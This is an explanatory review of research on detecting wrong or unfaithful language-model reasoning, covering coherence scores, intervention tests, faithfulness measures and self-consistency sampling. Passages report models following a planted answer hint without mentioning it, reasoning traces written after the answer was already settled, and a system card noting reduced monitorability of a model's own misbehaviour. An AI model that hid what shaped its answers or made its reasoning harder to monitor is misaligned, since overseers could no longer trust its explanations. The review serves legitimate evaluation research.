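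Total effect = Σ_paths Π_links (effect of each link)

Suppose a discount brings in 200 more orders a week, each extra 100 orders add half a day to delivery, and each extra day adds 2 percentage points to the cancellation rate. The discount then adds 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 points through slower delivery. If the better price lowers the rate by 3 points, the total effect is −1 point, so the discount reduces the cancellation rate overall.

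The model may have left out a real effect or drawn the wrong conclusion, so the flag is a reason to ask it, "How would discounts reduce cancellations, and is that effect strong enough to outweigh the delays?" Its reply can't show which mistake it made, because a model can invent another effect to defend its first answer. The retailer would need data on the size of both effects.

Agreement between the signs doesn't prove the conclusion either. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chain that runs from cold through narrowed blood vessels and higher blood pressure to stroke and death. Each link can hold, but ordinary cold may not raise blood pressure enough to cause a stroke. A graph with only plus and minus signs can't represent such thresholds.

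### Asking about each link alone

The fourth test separates a causal claim from the argument around it. The tester asks the model "Do longer delivery times cause cancellations?" without showing it the original answer. If the new answer is no, it contradicts the model's original reasoning.

Allein and colleagues tried this with nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1. They took 276 cause-and-effect claims from online discussions of climate change and told the models to write every chain of intermediate steps that could connect each cause to its effect. They then split the chains into more than 80,000 links and asked about each one separately, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

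The models affirmed most of the links, but this isn't reassuring because they also answered yes about half the time when Allein and colleagues swapped cause and effect. Some of those answers were reasonable, because climate processes can run both ways. For example, warming melts ice, and the darker surface left behind absorbs more heat.

A second test, which rewords "Does X cause Y?" as "Is Y caused by X?", suggests that feedback loops are only part of the explanation. The rewording should not change the answer, but on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1, disagreement between the two wordings ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones. Allein and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on associations between events and on the question's word order.

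The high rate of yes answers limits the test's usefulness. Suppose a model affirms 90% of correctly directed links (an invented figure) and 50% of reversed ones. A yes then multiplies the odds that the direction is right by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a no multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A rejected link is therefore worth investigating, but a yes adds little support. The test may do even worse on false links that the model wrote itself, because the association that produced the claim could also produce the yes.

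A stricter version requires the model to affirm every link in a chain and reject every reversed link. For 18 of the climate claims, Allein and colleagues picked one chain that the models mostly accepted by this standard and one that they mostly rejected. Ten graduate students then judged these 36 chains, with four students judging each chain. The students' majority verdict differed from the models' on half of the chains, as would be expected by chance. The students also barely agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.084, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were a poor standard for judging the models.

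### The negation test

A tester can also deny a claim instead of reversing it. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 that discounts will cut cancellations, it should give 0.2 that they will not. The two probabilities must sum to one because exactly one of the statements is true. "Discounts will raise cancellations" is not the denial of the first claim, since discounts may have no effect.

Meyer and colleagues' reworded requests for confidence included a version of this test. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) apply it to logical reasoning. They give a model some premises and ask whether a claim φ follows from them, then whether its denial ¬φ follows. For each question they compare the probabilities of the next word being "yes" or "no":

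p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Their measure of contradiction is the amount by which the two results exceed one:

v = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1)

If a model gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.5 to its denial, v is 0.3. The two values can sum to less than one here without contradiction, because when the premises don't settle whether the claim is true, the right answer to both questions is no.

A model that answers no to everything passes this check, because it never contradicts itself. Mohammad and Hasan therefore also measure *commitment*, the sum p(φ) + p(¬φ), and count how often the model takes a side. A model takes a side when it assigns one of the two statements a probability that is at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 higher than the other's.

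They tested four small open models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on 204 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic questions. Qwen2.5-3B had an average contradiction of 0.025, but it took a side on only 15 problems (7.4%). TinyLlama took a side on 79.4% and contradicted itself to some degree on every problem. A ranking by contradiction alone would put Qwen first. Qwen may have been right not to take a side on some problems, because FOLIO includes problems where the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion.

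A model that gives a high probability to both a claim and its denial is confidently wrong about one of them, and its confidence depends on how the question was put. The test misses errors that the model makes consistently, so a model that gives 0.95 to a false claim and 0.05 to its denial still passes.

### A coherence score for several traces

The tests so far examine one answer. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, compare the graphs of many reasoning traces for the same question. Their Graph Reasoning Coherence Score, or GRCS, takes five steps:

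1. **Sample.** The model answers the question 20 times. Each trace has three to six steps, and the model notes which earlier steps each one depends on.
2. **Build the graphs.** GPT-4o splits the steps into short facts. Each fact becomes a node, and each dependency becomes an arrow.
3. **Measure the edit distance.** *Graph edit distance* is the cost of turning one graph into another by adding, deleting or replacing nodes and arrows. Replacing a fact with one of similar meaning costs little. An algorithm finds a cheap way to match the two graphs, and the cost is then divided by their average size to give nGED.
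4. **Include the conclusions.** The similarity of two graphs is S = 0.4 × S_conc + 0.6 × exp(−5 × nGED²), where S_conc is the similarity in meaning of their final facts. The distance between them is d = 1 − S.
5. **Average.** With d̄ as the mean distance over all pairs of graphs, GRCS = 1 / (1 + d̄).

If every pair has nearly the same conclusion (S_conc = 0.9) and fairly similar steps (nGED = 0.3), S is 0.74 and GRCS is 0.80. If the conclusions are just as close but the steps differ widely (nGED = 0.8), S falls to 0.38 and GRCS to 0.62. A measure of agreement on the final answer alone would score both cases the same.

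GRCS measures whether traces resemble one another, so it cannot detect a contradiction they all share. For example, twenty copies of the discount answer would score a perfect 1.

Revalor and colleagues tested GRCS against faithfulness rather than correctness. They gave each model a growing portion of a trace and counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the model reached its answer before seeing all of it. They tested three open models on five sets of questions, for 15 combinations, and compared GRCS with two earlier measures of uncertainty in reasoning, CoTA and Topo-UQ, and two simple statistics, the spread and the entropy of the graph distances. GRCS correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of the 15 combinations, and had the strongest negative correlation of any measure in 8.

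By the formula, a high GRCS means that the traces agree, so more agreement surprisingly went with *less* faithful reasoning. Revalor and colleagues attribute this to models that confidently repeat the same flawed shortcut. Easy questions could produce the same pattern, though, because a model can answer them before reading the whole trace and will tend to solve them the same way each time. Since answers to easy questions are usually right, a high score could accompany either a repeated mistake or a simple correct answer, and the correlation with faithfulness doesn't show which is more common.

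The same graphs can also help choose an answer, by selecting the trace most similar to all the others. Compared with a majority vote, this lowered accuracy in smaller models and maintained or improved it in more capable ones. Revalor and colleagues argue that the majority vote had benefited from lucky guesses.

### Predicting correctness from the shape of a trace

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does test against correctness. Its method, CoT2Graph, splits a long trace into steps at words such as "therefore" and "however". Llama 3.1 8B then labels each pair of steps by whether the later one depends on the earlier one, how strongly, and in what way (for example, as an inference from it or only a comment on it). After merging repeated steps, the researchers train a graph neural network,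 a classifier that passes information along the links between steps, to predict whether the final answer is right.

The classifier uses only the position of each step and the type and strength of its connections, not the words of the trace. The main comparison used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One baseline used only the length of the trace, and the other, LCoT2Tree, represented the trace as a tree, in which lines of reasoning can branch but not merge.

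| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The figures are the share of traces for which the prediction was correct. Predictions based on the graph were about 2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the tree each time, and 3 to 8 points more accurate than those based on length. The gains are modest, and roughly a third of the predictions were still wrong.

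Banfi and colleagues also looked at which steps most influenced the classifier's predictions. When the classifier correctly predicted a right answer, it relied mostly on the first fifth to quarter of the trace, where the model defined the problem and planned its approach. For wrong answers, it relied more on later steps, where the model tried to combine many lines of reasoning at once.

The shape of the graph showed almost nothing about whether a particular step was false. A classifier trained to find false steps identified only 7.9% of them, while one trained to find redundant steps identified 66.5%. This is unsurprising because CoT2Graph ignores the text. If the discount answer had concluded that discounts will *raise* cancellations, its steps would have had the same connections and the answer would have received the same score. A signed causal check has to use the content of the steps,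 because the arrows show only which step depends on which.

### Similar graphs for right and wrong diagnoses

Patel's clinical graphs do include the content of the reasoning, but comparing them didn't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. For each case, Patel paired models that were both right or both wrong and measured how similar their graphs were. Similarity averaged 0.488 for the 738 right pairs and 0.484 for the 374 wrong pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

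These numbers measure how similar two models' graphs are, not how coherent an individual answer is. Graphs from two models with right diagnoses were no more alike than graphs from two models with wrong ones, so agreement between graphs did not help identify which pairs to trust.

The similarity measure is also crude. It combines five components, including shared findings, shared diagnoses and the mix of link types. Two explanations of different cases can use similar proportions of "supports" and "argues against" without sharing any findings. Patel found that form accounted for about 89% of the score's value, and shared findings and diagnoses for about 0.3%. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, slightly below the 0.488 for correct diagnoses. Two extractions of the same explanation scored 0.825.

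The result therefore counts against using overall graph similarity as a sign of correctness. Patel didn't look for contradictions within each graph, so whether they would reveal wrong diagnoses remains unknown. To test this, one could count the contradictions in each graph, such as a finding that the model cites both for and against the same diagnosis, and compare the counts for right and wrong answers.

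### Token-probability confidence when the reasoning is broken

If a model's confidence reflected how well its steps fit together, damaging the connections between them should change which answers it prefers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this for confidence computed from token probabilities. The three measures they used average over the whole trace, unlike the probability of a single chosen option in Kumaran's experiments. One is the average log-likelihood, which is high when the model finds each word predictable:

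R = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier steps, earlier tokens in this step)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trace. Three small open models each wrote ten answers per question, and the confidence measure selected one. Kim and Kim then recalculated the confidence after damaging the traces. In one version, they removed the earlier steps from the formula and scored each step as if nothing had come before it. In another, they put the steps in random order. The final answers stayed the same, so the damage affected only which one was selected.

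| Model | Intact traces | Earlier steps hidden | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.3% | 32.1% | 34.6% |

Shuffling lowered the accuracy of the selected answers, averaged over five benchmarks, by about 2 points for Qwen and Llama and raised it by about 2 points for Phi. Kim and Kim also cut off the ends of traces and reworded the steps. They report an average accuracy loss of less than 1% across their disruptions, although several of the losses in their tables are larger. They conclude that these measures mainly reflect how fluent and familiar each sentence is.

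The averages overstate the case, because on some benchmarks accuracy had little room to fall. AR-LSAT has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%, and the three models scored between 16% and 23% with intact traces. On MATH-500, Qwen's selected answers were already 95.6% correct. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest GPQA questions, Qwen's accuracy had more room to fall, and shuffling cut it from 52.0% to 44.4%. On LogiQA, a logic benchmark, Qwen's accuracy rose slightly, from 52.2% to 53.0%.

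So this kind of confidence responds to broken reasoning only in some settings. A fluent argument with a missing or misplaced step can still score high, so a causal check could add information. Kim and Kim propose a contrastive measure meant to isolate the part of the score that comes from the connections between steps, and they report that it selects better answers than the standard measures.

### Coherent explanations with the wrong cause

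An explanation can pass every test in this section and still give the wrong cause, even when the action it recommends works. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) studied this in two technical tasks where measurements could show whether an action worked and whether the explanation for it was right. An explanation was *grounded* if the mechanism it described matched the changes in those measurements.

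The first task was compiler optimisation, which means choosing how to translate a program into machine code so that it runs faster. Suppose a model recommends a setting because it will reduce the time spent fetching data from memory. The program does run faster, but it spends just as long fetching data, so the gain came from something else. The model's causal chain is coherent and its advice is good, but its explanation is false. In this task, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of grounded explanations.

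The second task was hyperparameter tuning, adjusting the settings that control how a machine-learning model trains. The gap was reversed, at −30 points. The models often diagnosed the problem correctly and then chose a change that didn't fix it. Chacón Sartori's explanation is that the effects of tuning are easy to observe, while much of what happens inside a compiler and processor is hidden, and in that case models fall back on general knowledge that leads them to good actions for the wrong reasons. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and the 61-point difference between their gaps has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 33 to 91.

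The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a coherence check would have missed the wrong explanations in the first task and the failed actions in the second. Finding the wrong explanations required measuring the mechanism itself, which in the compiler example means checking whether memory access changed as well as whether the program ran faster.

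## Testing whether the cited reasons affect the answer

An *intervention test* checks whether the reasons a model cites affect its answer. In the earlier loan example, the tester changed the cited income and looked for a change in the decision. The tester can also change a fact that the model didn't cite, which should usually not change the answer. Both tests measure faithfulness, so they help find confident errors only to the extent that unfaithful explanations are more common when the answer is wrong.

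### One prescription, two tests

In an invented example, a man has a bacterial throat infection that doctors would normally treat with penicillin. He mentions that penicillin once upset his stomach and that his brother did well on clarithromycin, another antibiotic. The model recommends clarithromycin with 95% confidence and gives a penicillin allergy as its reason. The recommendation is wrong because an upset stomach is a common side effect of penicillin, not an allergy.

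The tester first asks the unaltered question several times to check whether the model's answer changes at random, which could make an edit seem to matter when it doesn't. The tester then deletes the mention of the upset stomach, which the model cited as an allergy, and asks again in a new conversation. Finally, the tester restores that detail, deletes the brother's experience, which the model didn't cite, and asks again.

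| Without the upset stomach | Without the brother's experience | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Clarithromycin | The cited reason affects the answer, and the brother's experience apparently doesn't. The explanation looks faithful. |
| Penicillin | Penicillin | Both facts affect the answer. The explanation is incomplete. |
| Clarithromycin | Penicillin | The brother's experience affects the answer. The allergy looks like a rationalisation. |
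| Clarithromycin | Clarithromycin | Neither fact is needed on its own. Either may be enough without the other, or something else determines the answer. |

Clarithromycin is the wrong choice in all four rows, so the result doesn't show whether the answer is right, but a reviewer can use it to decide where to look. In the first row, the recommendation depends on the supposed allergy, which the reviewer can check and reject. In the third, correcting the model about the allergy might not change the recommendation.

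The tester can resolve the last row by deleting both facts at once. If the model then chooses penicillin, either fact alone was enough to make it choose clarithromycin. Medical cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use a clue and still give the same answer without it.

The meaning of a changed answer also depends on which uncited fact the tester changes. The brother's experience is irrelevant to the prescription, so any effect it has on the answer is a fault. If the tester had changed the man's other medicines instead, a new answer might be sensible, and the only flaw would be that the explanation left them out.

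### Removing cited concepts from exam questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran the first of these tests on six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. They used 150 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers then deleted the explicit mentions of one concept at a time and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score, or CFS, is a simple proportion:

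CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five reasons: the facial malformations, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and an underactive parathyroid gland. Deleting the malformations or the substance use did not change the answer, but deleting any of the other three did, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

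Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. Right answers had a lower average score than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a misleading guide to faithfulness, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then cite clinical facts that didn't influence it.

Overlapping clues could produce the same result, because an easy question may contain more signs of the disease than a model needs. The scores rose with question difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.41), as expected under either explanation.

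Random changes in the answers are a more serious problem, because the study does not describe repeating the unaltered question as a control for the deletions. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked each question ten times, and OpenBioLLM-8B had an average answer consistency of 73%. If the deletion test sampled answers in the same way, at least 27% of the model's repeat answers would have differed from the first with nothing deleted, and its average CFS was only 0.28. By the same reasoning, at most about 8% of MedGemma's repeat answers could have changed by chance, well below its score of 0.23. GPT-4o-mini's answer to the newborn question was also unstable, changing after one of three rewordings meant to keep every clinical detail.

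Agreement between models was also a poor guide to faithfulness. On average, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Bolla and colleagues infer that models can agree on an answer for different reasons. Some of the difference may be in wording, though, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly.

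Unexpectedly, wrong answers tended to have higher scores than correct ones. The averages and confidence intervals imply an AUROC of about 0.69 for detecting errors, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. A reviewer who trusted answers because their cited reasons mattered would have been more likely to trust a wrong answer than a correct one. Part of this signal may come from unstable answers, and a reviewer can measure instability more easily by repeating the question. The study doesn't report the score separately for answers given with high confidence.

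In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. Blanking out one reasoning step's content in the question changed the answer only about 10% of the time. They also added a hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", to test an influence that the models might not cite. When the hint was wrong, the models still chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did about half the time.

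A hint in the prompt, such as a diagnosis the user suggests, can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. A reader can't detect this from the explanation alone, but a tester can delete the hint and ask again. If the answer changes, the explanation left out something that mattered, though the new answer may also be wrong.

### Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers are different targets

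*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether automatic signals can identify unfaithful reasoning. It used 1,303 traces from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which human annotators labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful. The traces came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Answer | Faithful traces | Unfaithful traces | Metrics' AUROC for unfaithfulness | Judge's AUROC for unfaithfulness |
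|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 0.63–0.67 for the best three | 0.830 |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | None detectably above chance | 0.679 |

The metrics included how removing a step affected the probability of the answer, how well each step followed from earlier ones, and how the steps were linked. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question and the full response but not the correct answer. Its AUROC over all the traces was 0.782.

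On the 633 traces for which every metric was available, predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the metrics. The counts in the table give nearly the same result: 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, and 71% of the faithful ones had right answers. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, or 0.70. This signal is useful only as a baseline, because it requires the answer key. The result suggests that much of the metrics' apparent performance came from the link between unfaithfulness and error, which disappears when all the answers being compared are wrong.

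For this report, the question is how well unfaithful reasoning predicts a wrong answer. A perfect detector of unfaithfulness would flag all 340 unfaithful traces, 233 of which have wrong answers, for a precision of 69%. But it would miss the 281 wrong answers with faithful reasoning, so its recall would be 45% and its AUROC for wrong answers 0.66. Even perfect knowledge of faithfulness would therefore be a mediocre error signal on this benchmark. The judge's unfaithfulness score predicted wrong answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.684, perhaps because the judge also detected some of the errors.

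Both directions depend on the labels. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was correct. They may therefore have judged the reasoning behind wrong answers more harshly, which would exaggerate the link between unfaithfulness and error. The metrics' failure on wrong answers also doesn't prove that they carry no signal, since the confidence intervals are consistent with modest effects.

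The step-removal score treats reasoning as more faithful if removing a step changes the probability of the answer more. Interpreted this way, it had an AUROC of 0.349, so it tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the missing step again, while a rationalisation built around a given answer may no longer support that answer without the step. The low scores of correct answers in the MedQA study could have a similar cause.

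### Detectors that read the final answer

A detector can receive a whole reasoning trace and still base its score on the last line. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. FORCE keeps the reasoning but replaces the final answer in every trace with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the lines that state the final answer.

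In the toy question from the first section, a model reasons that 3! = 3 and chooses A. FORCE changes the final answer to the correct one, B, and REMOVE deletes it, but both leave the working unchanged. The trace keeps its original label of "wrong" in both cases, and a detector that evaluates the reasoning should still flag it as suspect.

The researchers applied the tests to five models and four benchmarks, with ten sampled traces per question. These are the AUROCs across the five models on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems:

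| Detector | What it measures | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | Identical answers | 0.50 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Semantic negentropy | Concentration of answers on one meaning | 0.50 | 0.54–0.80 |
| RACE | Agreement among answers and reasoning | 0.37–0.73 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Non-contradiction | Absence of contradictions between responses | 0.64–0.71 | 0.65–0.73 |
| TRACT | Surface features of the reasoning | 0.67–0.80 | 0.63–0.81 |

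Exact-match repetition and semantic negentropy scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE for every model on every benchmark. Both measure agreement among the final answers, which FORCE makes identical.

RACE, the graded score described earlier, was unstable. With Gemma 3 27B on graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.24 under FORCE, far below chance, and 0.59 under REMOVE. When Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed traces one step at a time, RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared.

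FORCE puts the right answer after wrong reasoning, which should make errors easier to find with a check for mismatches between the two. RACE includes a term for how well the reasoning predicts the answer, but this was evidently not enough to make the full score reliable.

TRACT, the researchers' own detector, counts features such as self-directed questions, growth in hedging and differences in vocabulary between traces. It was the most stable detector, partly because it is designed to discard the answer announcement before scoring. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 across all settings. TRACT looks for signs of wandering and does not check whether each step is valid, so it could miss a wrong answer supported by a direct, fluent argument.

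The value of contradictions between responses depends heavily on the task. They remained informative on the maths problems, but on the science questions a detector based on them had an AUROC of only 0.32 to 0.56.

A detector that fails these tests may still be good at finding wrong answers, because agreement among final answers can be a useful signal. But its score is weak evidence about the reasoning, and combining it with a separate measure of answer agreement may count the same evidence twice.

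### How far the trace reflects the computation

If a model settles on its answer before writing the reasoning, the steps may have little to do with that answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such early commitment in nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the hidden states to estimate the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this exceeded 0.3. They compared this with whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

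The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches that the researchers classified, the model kept writing after its estimated commitment had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that many of them did not contribute to the answer.

These results are more about when a model settles on an answer than whether its reasoning is true. A model can settle on an answer early and then write a valid argument for it. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it counts a model firmly committed to a wrong answer as uncommitted. The 61.9% figure therefore gives little information about how confident errors form.

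Reasoning seems to matter more on harder tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had led to right answers, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. They recorded how often Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before corruption | Wrong after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
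| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had altered numbers or operations in the school maths benchmark and used false statements in the other two, so they swapped the two kinds of corruption. False statements in school maths led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of corruption. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was less likely to carry the error forward.

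Jia and Mu see a problem for monitoring on easy tasks, where the model ignores its written steps, and on hard tasks, where an error spreads before anyone can intervene. The second problem is less serious for a reviewer who checks the finished answer before acting on it. Wrong answers are also more common on hard tasks, and a false step is more likely to have caused them there. But a false step is still far from proof of a wrong answer, since even on BIG-Bench Hard, 59% of the corrupted traces did not end in one.

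The evidence from factual questions is less encouraging. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, showed models a document that contradicted a known fact and varied how much weight the prompt gave to the document and to the model's own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers under two prompts. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the explanations for opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for answers that agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

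For obscure facts, the models' stated confidence correlated with whether they had known the fact beforehand, but only weakly (0.134). Jeripity Venkata concludes that readers should look at a model's confidence rather than its argument. The similarity scores don't fully support that conclusion, because two explanations can share nearly every sentence and still differ in the one that matters.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reported a decrease in monitorability. This means that the model's reasoning contained less evidence of its own misbehaviour, which is different from evidence of wrong answers.

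### Useful contradictions in unfaithful explanations

A text check can still find similar explanations given for opposite answers, as one pair from that experiment shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, after seeing a document that called him a politician. It rejected the document under one prompt and accepted it under the other, stating a confidence of 4 out of 5 both times. Both explanations described the comet he co-discovered in 1965 and his work as a guitar teacher, and their similarity was 0.916.

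A mismatch check might separate the right answer from the wrong one, though neither the confidence nor the overall similarity of the text does. A reader who saw only the facts about comets and guitar teaching would infer "astronomer" or "musician" and would flag "politician". The check could still fail, because the explanation for the wrong answer also suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. A reader who accepted this would let the answer pass, though a stricter one would notice that the model gave no evidence for it.

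The facts about his career evidently did not determine the wrong answer, so the explanation is a poor account of how the model reached it. But the explanation is useful because it includes relevant knowledge that the model had and its answer did not reflect, so a reader can compare the two. A perfectly faithful explanation might have stated only that the model was following the document, which would be consistent with the error.

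Other unfaithful explanations contain no such clue. Angdembay and colleagues describe a maths problem that Llama 3.1 8B first got wrong. When given a hint towards the right option, the model wrote a locally coherent derivation of that option without mentioning the hint. If a model can do the same for a wrong option, a reader will find no mismatch between the working and the answer. The reader would have to check the working or ask again without the hint.

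## Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked the same question again, so disagreement among its answers suggests that any one of them may be wrong.

### From repeated answers to a score

Self-consistency sampling takes four steps:

1. The tester asks the question several times, each time in a new conversation. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word, must be above zero, or the answers will be nearly identical.
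2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and ignores the reasoning. It treats equivalent forms, such as 26 and 26.00, as the same.
3. The most common answer becomes the model's answer.
4. The tester measures how much the samples disagree. The simplest measure is the share that gave the winning answer.

Many systems stop at the vote and discard the disagreement. Detecting errors requires the fourth step.

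Free text makes answers harder to compare. Suppose a tester asks five times when a museum opened and gets "1929", "in 1929", "it opened in 1929", "1931" and "1931". A program that compares the wording finds four different answers, although there are only two. *Semantic entropy* therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model trained to recognise implication usually judges. The entropy is

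H = −Σ_g p_g ln p_g

where p_g is the share of samples in group g. The museum answers split three to two:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If all five agree, there is one group with a share of 1:

H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Five different answers would give the maximum, ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Without grouping, the museum answers would score 1.33, because differences in wording would count as disagreement. The grouping rule can also be too strict. "November 1929" implies "1929", but "1929" does not imply "November 1929", so the rule puts these compatible answers in separate groups.

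Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers per prompt from each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 130 prompts were maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a constraint, such as writing about the weather without using digits. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 model-prompt pairs, and 40 of those unanimous answers (9.5%) were wrong. The answers disagreed in the other 99 pairs, where 61 of the majority answers (62%) were wrong. Even one differing answer was a strong warning sign, since the accuracy reported at different entropy thresholds implies that about half of the majority answers with a four-to-one split were wrong.

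Flagging every disagreement would catch 61 of the 101 errors. The other 40 errors have an entropy of zero, as do 381 correct answers, so the AUROC within this zero-entropy group is 0.5.

The overall figures probably overstate how well the method works. The AUROC was 0.963 for instructions with a constraint but only 0.680 for maths and 0.656 for multiple choice. For the constrained instructions, a program first checked whether each response followed the instruction, and the entropy measured how much those verdicts varied. Anyone with such a program could use its verdict directly instead of the entropy.

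### Errors that the model repeats

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9 each time, five samples will all contain it 59% of the time, and twenty will all contain it 12% of the time. Twenty samples will therefore usually show some disagreement, but a right answer with the same probability would produce just as much, so the level of disagreement wouldn't distinguish the two.

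*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 answers to the same question. One is the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, and the other 15 are random samples. An error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing, and inconsistent if any of them differs from the rest. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors.

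Tan and colleagues compared detectors on four open models and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA. For each combination of model and question set, they built two test sets, one with self-consistent errors and one with inconsistent errors, each mixed with an equal number of right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
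|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy lost the most, but much of its loss follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, so it ties with every unanimous right answer and ranks as less suspect than every other right answer. If 90% of the right answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because a tie counts as half. The definition also inflates the AUROC for inconsistent errors, since each of them involves some disagreement.

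P(True) and the probes don't measure agreement, so their drops in performance on self-consistent errors are better evidence about the errors themselves. These errors are harder to tell from right answers even in the model's hidden states.

The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe of its hidden states gives another error score. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores. For self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08 with probes trained on the other question set and 0.06 with probes trained on the same one. The second model helps partly because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

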